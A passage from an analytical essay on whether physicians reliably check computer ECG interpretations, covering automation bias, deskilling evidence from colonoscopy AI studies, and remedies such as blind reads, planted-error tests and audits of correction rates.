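Green goes further and concludes that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually to the defendants' detriment. Green argues that requiring human oversight therefore gives governments "a false sense of security" and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors onto frontline staff.

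The ECG evidence does not support the strongest version of this argument. Overreaders in Smith and colleagues' study removed far more errors than they added. One likely reason is that the reader can check the computer's statement against the tracing. A judge given a prediction that a defendant will be arrested within two years cannot yet check it against the outcome. Green also acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

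Green's proposed remedy applies to ECGs better than the general pessimism about human oversight does. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve that justification. Green wrote about governments, but a hospital could follow the same principle by measuring its correction rate before telling patients or regulators that a physician checks every ECG.

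### Whether the overread has weakened

No published study appears to have followed the correction rate at one hospital over the years, or the ECG skill of the same physicians as they work with a program. The idea that physicians once checked these programs carefully and gradually stopped therefore remains untested.

Overreaders corrected 72% of errors on atrial fibrillation in the 2006 paper and 62% in the 2019 paper, but this difference does not establish that review got worse. The papers studied different hospitals, the margin of error around the later figure reaches 71%, and the two groups were reading different programs' mistakes. A better program can also lower the correction rate of an unchanged reader. Suppose a program makes 60 easy errors, of which the reader corrects 90%, and 40 hard ones, of which the reader corrects 45%. The reader corrects 54 + 18 = 72 of the 100. If engineers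 then remove 40 of the easy errors, the reader corrects 18 + 18 = 36 of the remaining 60, and the rate falls to 60% although the reader is as careful as before. A fair comparison over time needs the same errors, or equally difficult ones, in each period.

Nor is it clear that there was a stronger check to decline from, since quick verification was part of the plan from the start.

The concern that readers lose skill is plausible, and family doctors have voiced it. In *Can we trust our ECG machines?*, a column for British general practitioners, Wetherell (2014) presented five tracings with wrong machine statements, four of which reported atrial fibrillation. As a result, one patient had started warfarin, a blood thinner, and a drug to slow the heart. Wetherell advised switching off the machine's analysis and looking at the tracing. A later correction explained that the third printed tracing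 actually showed atrial flutter, from a patient who did have atrial fibrillation, and Wetherell thanked the readers who had noticed. Wetherell chose the examples to make a point, so they cannot show how common such errors are. The correction, however, is a small instance of effective review, by readers who had time to look and a way to report what they found.

Researchers have studied loss of skill more directly in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, assessed how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points with a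 margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the result.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after using an AI aid. The six experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the aid and 27.2% after its removal. The seven inexperienced ones improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid, but their gain was no longer statistically significant after its removal. Compared with before the aid, six of the 13 did worse after its removal, five did better and two stayed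 the same.

The two studies' results may differ because they measured performance at different times. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the aid was removed, while Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided examinations during a period when the same endoscopists were using AI for other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They also cite a study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when an aid was on, which could explain why people search less thoroughly once they are used to the aid.

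Overreaders are closer to the Polish endoscopists, since the machine statement is always there. If something similar happens with ECGs, a reader may come to look mainly where the statement points and overlook a pacemaker spike or P wave that the machine missed elsewhere on the tracing. But reading a finished tracing differs from steering a camera through the bowel, so the colonoscopy results are a reason to run the same test on ECG readers but not evidence of what it would find.

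### Remedies and what they cost

Wetherell advised switching the analysis off, but that would remove the correct statements as well as the wrong ones. At the error rates in most hospital studies, this would hurt less experienced readers more than it helped them. The more promising remedies keep the computer's statement and change how or when the reader sees it.

A hospital could hide every computer interpretation until the overreader has written an impression. At the 97 seconds that Grauer and colleagues cited for an unaided reading, 200 tracings a day would take a reader about 5.4 hours, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 hours with the computer's help. Few hospitals would accept the extra time, particularly as the reader's fee is the same either way. Hiding the interpretation on a random tenth of the tracings would add only 16 to 24 minutes a day.

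Research on automation gives some support for having the overreader read only a tenth of the tracings blind. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. A blind tenth would return the whole task to the overreader about 20 times a day, without warning. It would also keep the overreader in practice and regularly provide independent readings to compare with the program's. The experiments concerned people supervising automated systems, so a hospital would need to check that the benefit carries over to the other nine-tenths of the queue.

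The hospital could measure the correction rate directly by adding old tracings with known diagnoses to the queue, each with a wrong statement attached, and recording how often the reader corrected it. Planting two errors among 200 tracings a day would give the hospital the 77 it needs in about eight weeks and add less than two minutes of reading a day. The planted errors should be mistakes that a real program has made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. They should also stay the same from year to year to allow a fair comparison over time, which nobody has yet made.

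The method has risks. The software would have to keep planted reports out of patients' files, and one failure could do more harm than the exercise prevents. Readers who know that some errors are deliberate may look more carefully, but they may also learn to recognise the planted tracings by a missing history or an unfamiliar name, which would make the measured rate better than the real one.

Audits avoid these problems because they use ordinary reports that have already been signed. A second expert rereads a random sample without seeing the machine statement or the signed report, and the first reader is shown the disagreements. Gitau also recommends audits, so that developers can use the pattern of errors to improve the system. The drawback is that a separate rate for each overreader would take hundreds of rereadings per person. The second expert can be wrong too, so a third would have to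 settle the differences.

Reviewing only the tracings that the program labels with an abnormal rhythm would have missed nearly half of the rhythm errors in Shah and Rubin's sample. The program printed an abnormal rhythm on about 324 of 2,112 tracings, and these contained about 132 of its 254 rhythm errors. A reader who checked only those tracings and corrected 90% of their errors would remove 119, while a reader who checked every tracing and corrected 72% of the errors would remove 183.

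Checking only the computer's abnormal statements covers a smaller share of its rhythm errors when abnormal rhythms are more common. At Shah and Rubin's error rates, it would cover 83% of the confusions between sinus and non-sinus rhythm in a clinic where 5% of people have an abnormal rhythm, but only 37% on a ward where 30% do. The remaining errors are arrhythmias and pacemakers that the computer missed.

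The reader's time is better divided unequally. At 49 seconds a tracing, Shah and Rubin's whole sample would take about 29 hours. In that time, the reader could spend the full 97 seconds on each abnormal statement and 40 seconds on each "sinus rhythm".

### The case for keeping an imperfect check

Defenders of the overread can point out that it removes most of the computer's errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, uses the same figures as evidence of automation bias because clinicians accepted wrong atrial fibrillation statements in a quarter of cases, but they rejected them in the other three-quarters. In the example above, 190 of 1,000 statements would stay wrong without the overread, compared with 53 with it, so a hospital that abandoned the overread because it is imperfect would more than triple its errors.

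This defence is sound for a program that is wrong on 19% of its statements and a reader who corrects 72% of those errors. It weakens as the program improves, and also if the first reader has already caught most of what the overreader catches. Counting signed reports would not reveal either problem.

The other defence of physician overread is that it keeps someone responsible. Patients can reasonably want a named physician to answer for a diagnosis, and the flight-simulator evidence suggests that being responsible for accuracy can make people check more carefully. Green's worry about blame also applies here. An overreader can answer for a careless reading, but the hospital decides how many tracings are in the queue, whether the chart is open beside them and how soon they are read. If signing the reading makes the overreader solely responsible, the hospital has less reason to change any of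 this. Reporting the correction rate for the whole service, as well as for individual readers, would make the hospital answerable for these conditions too.
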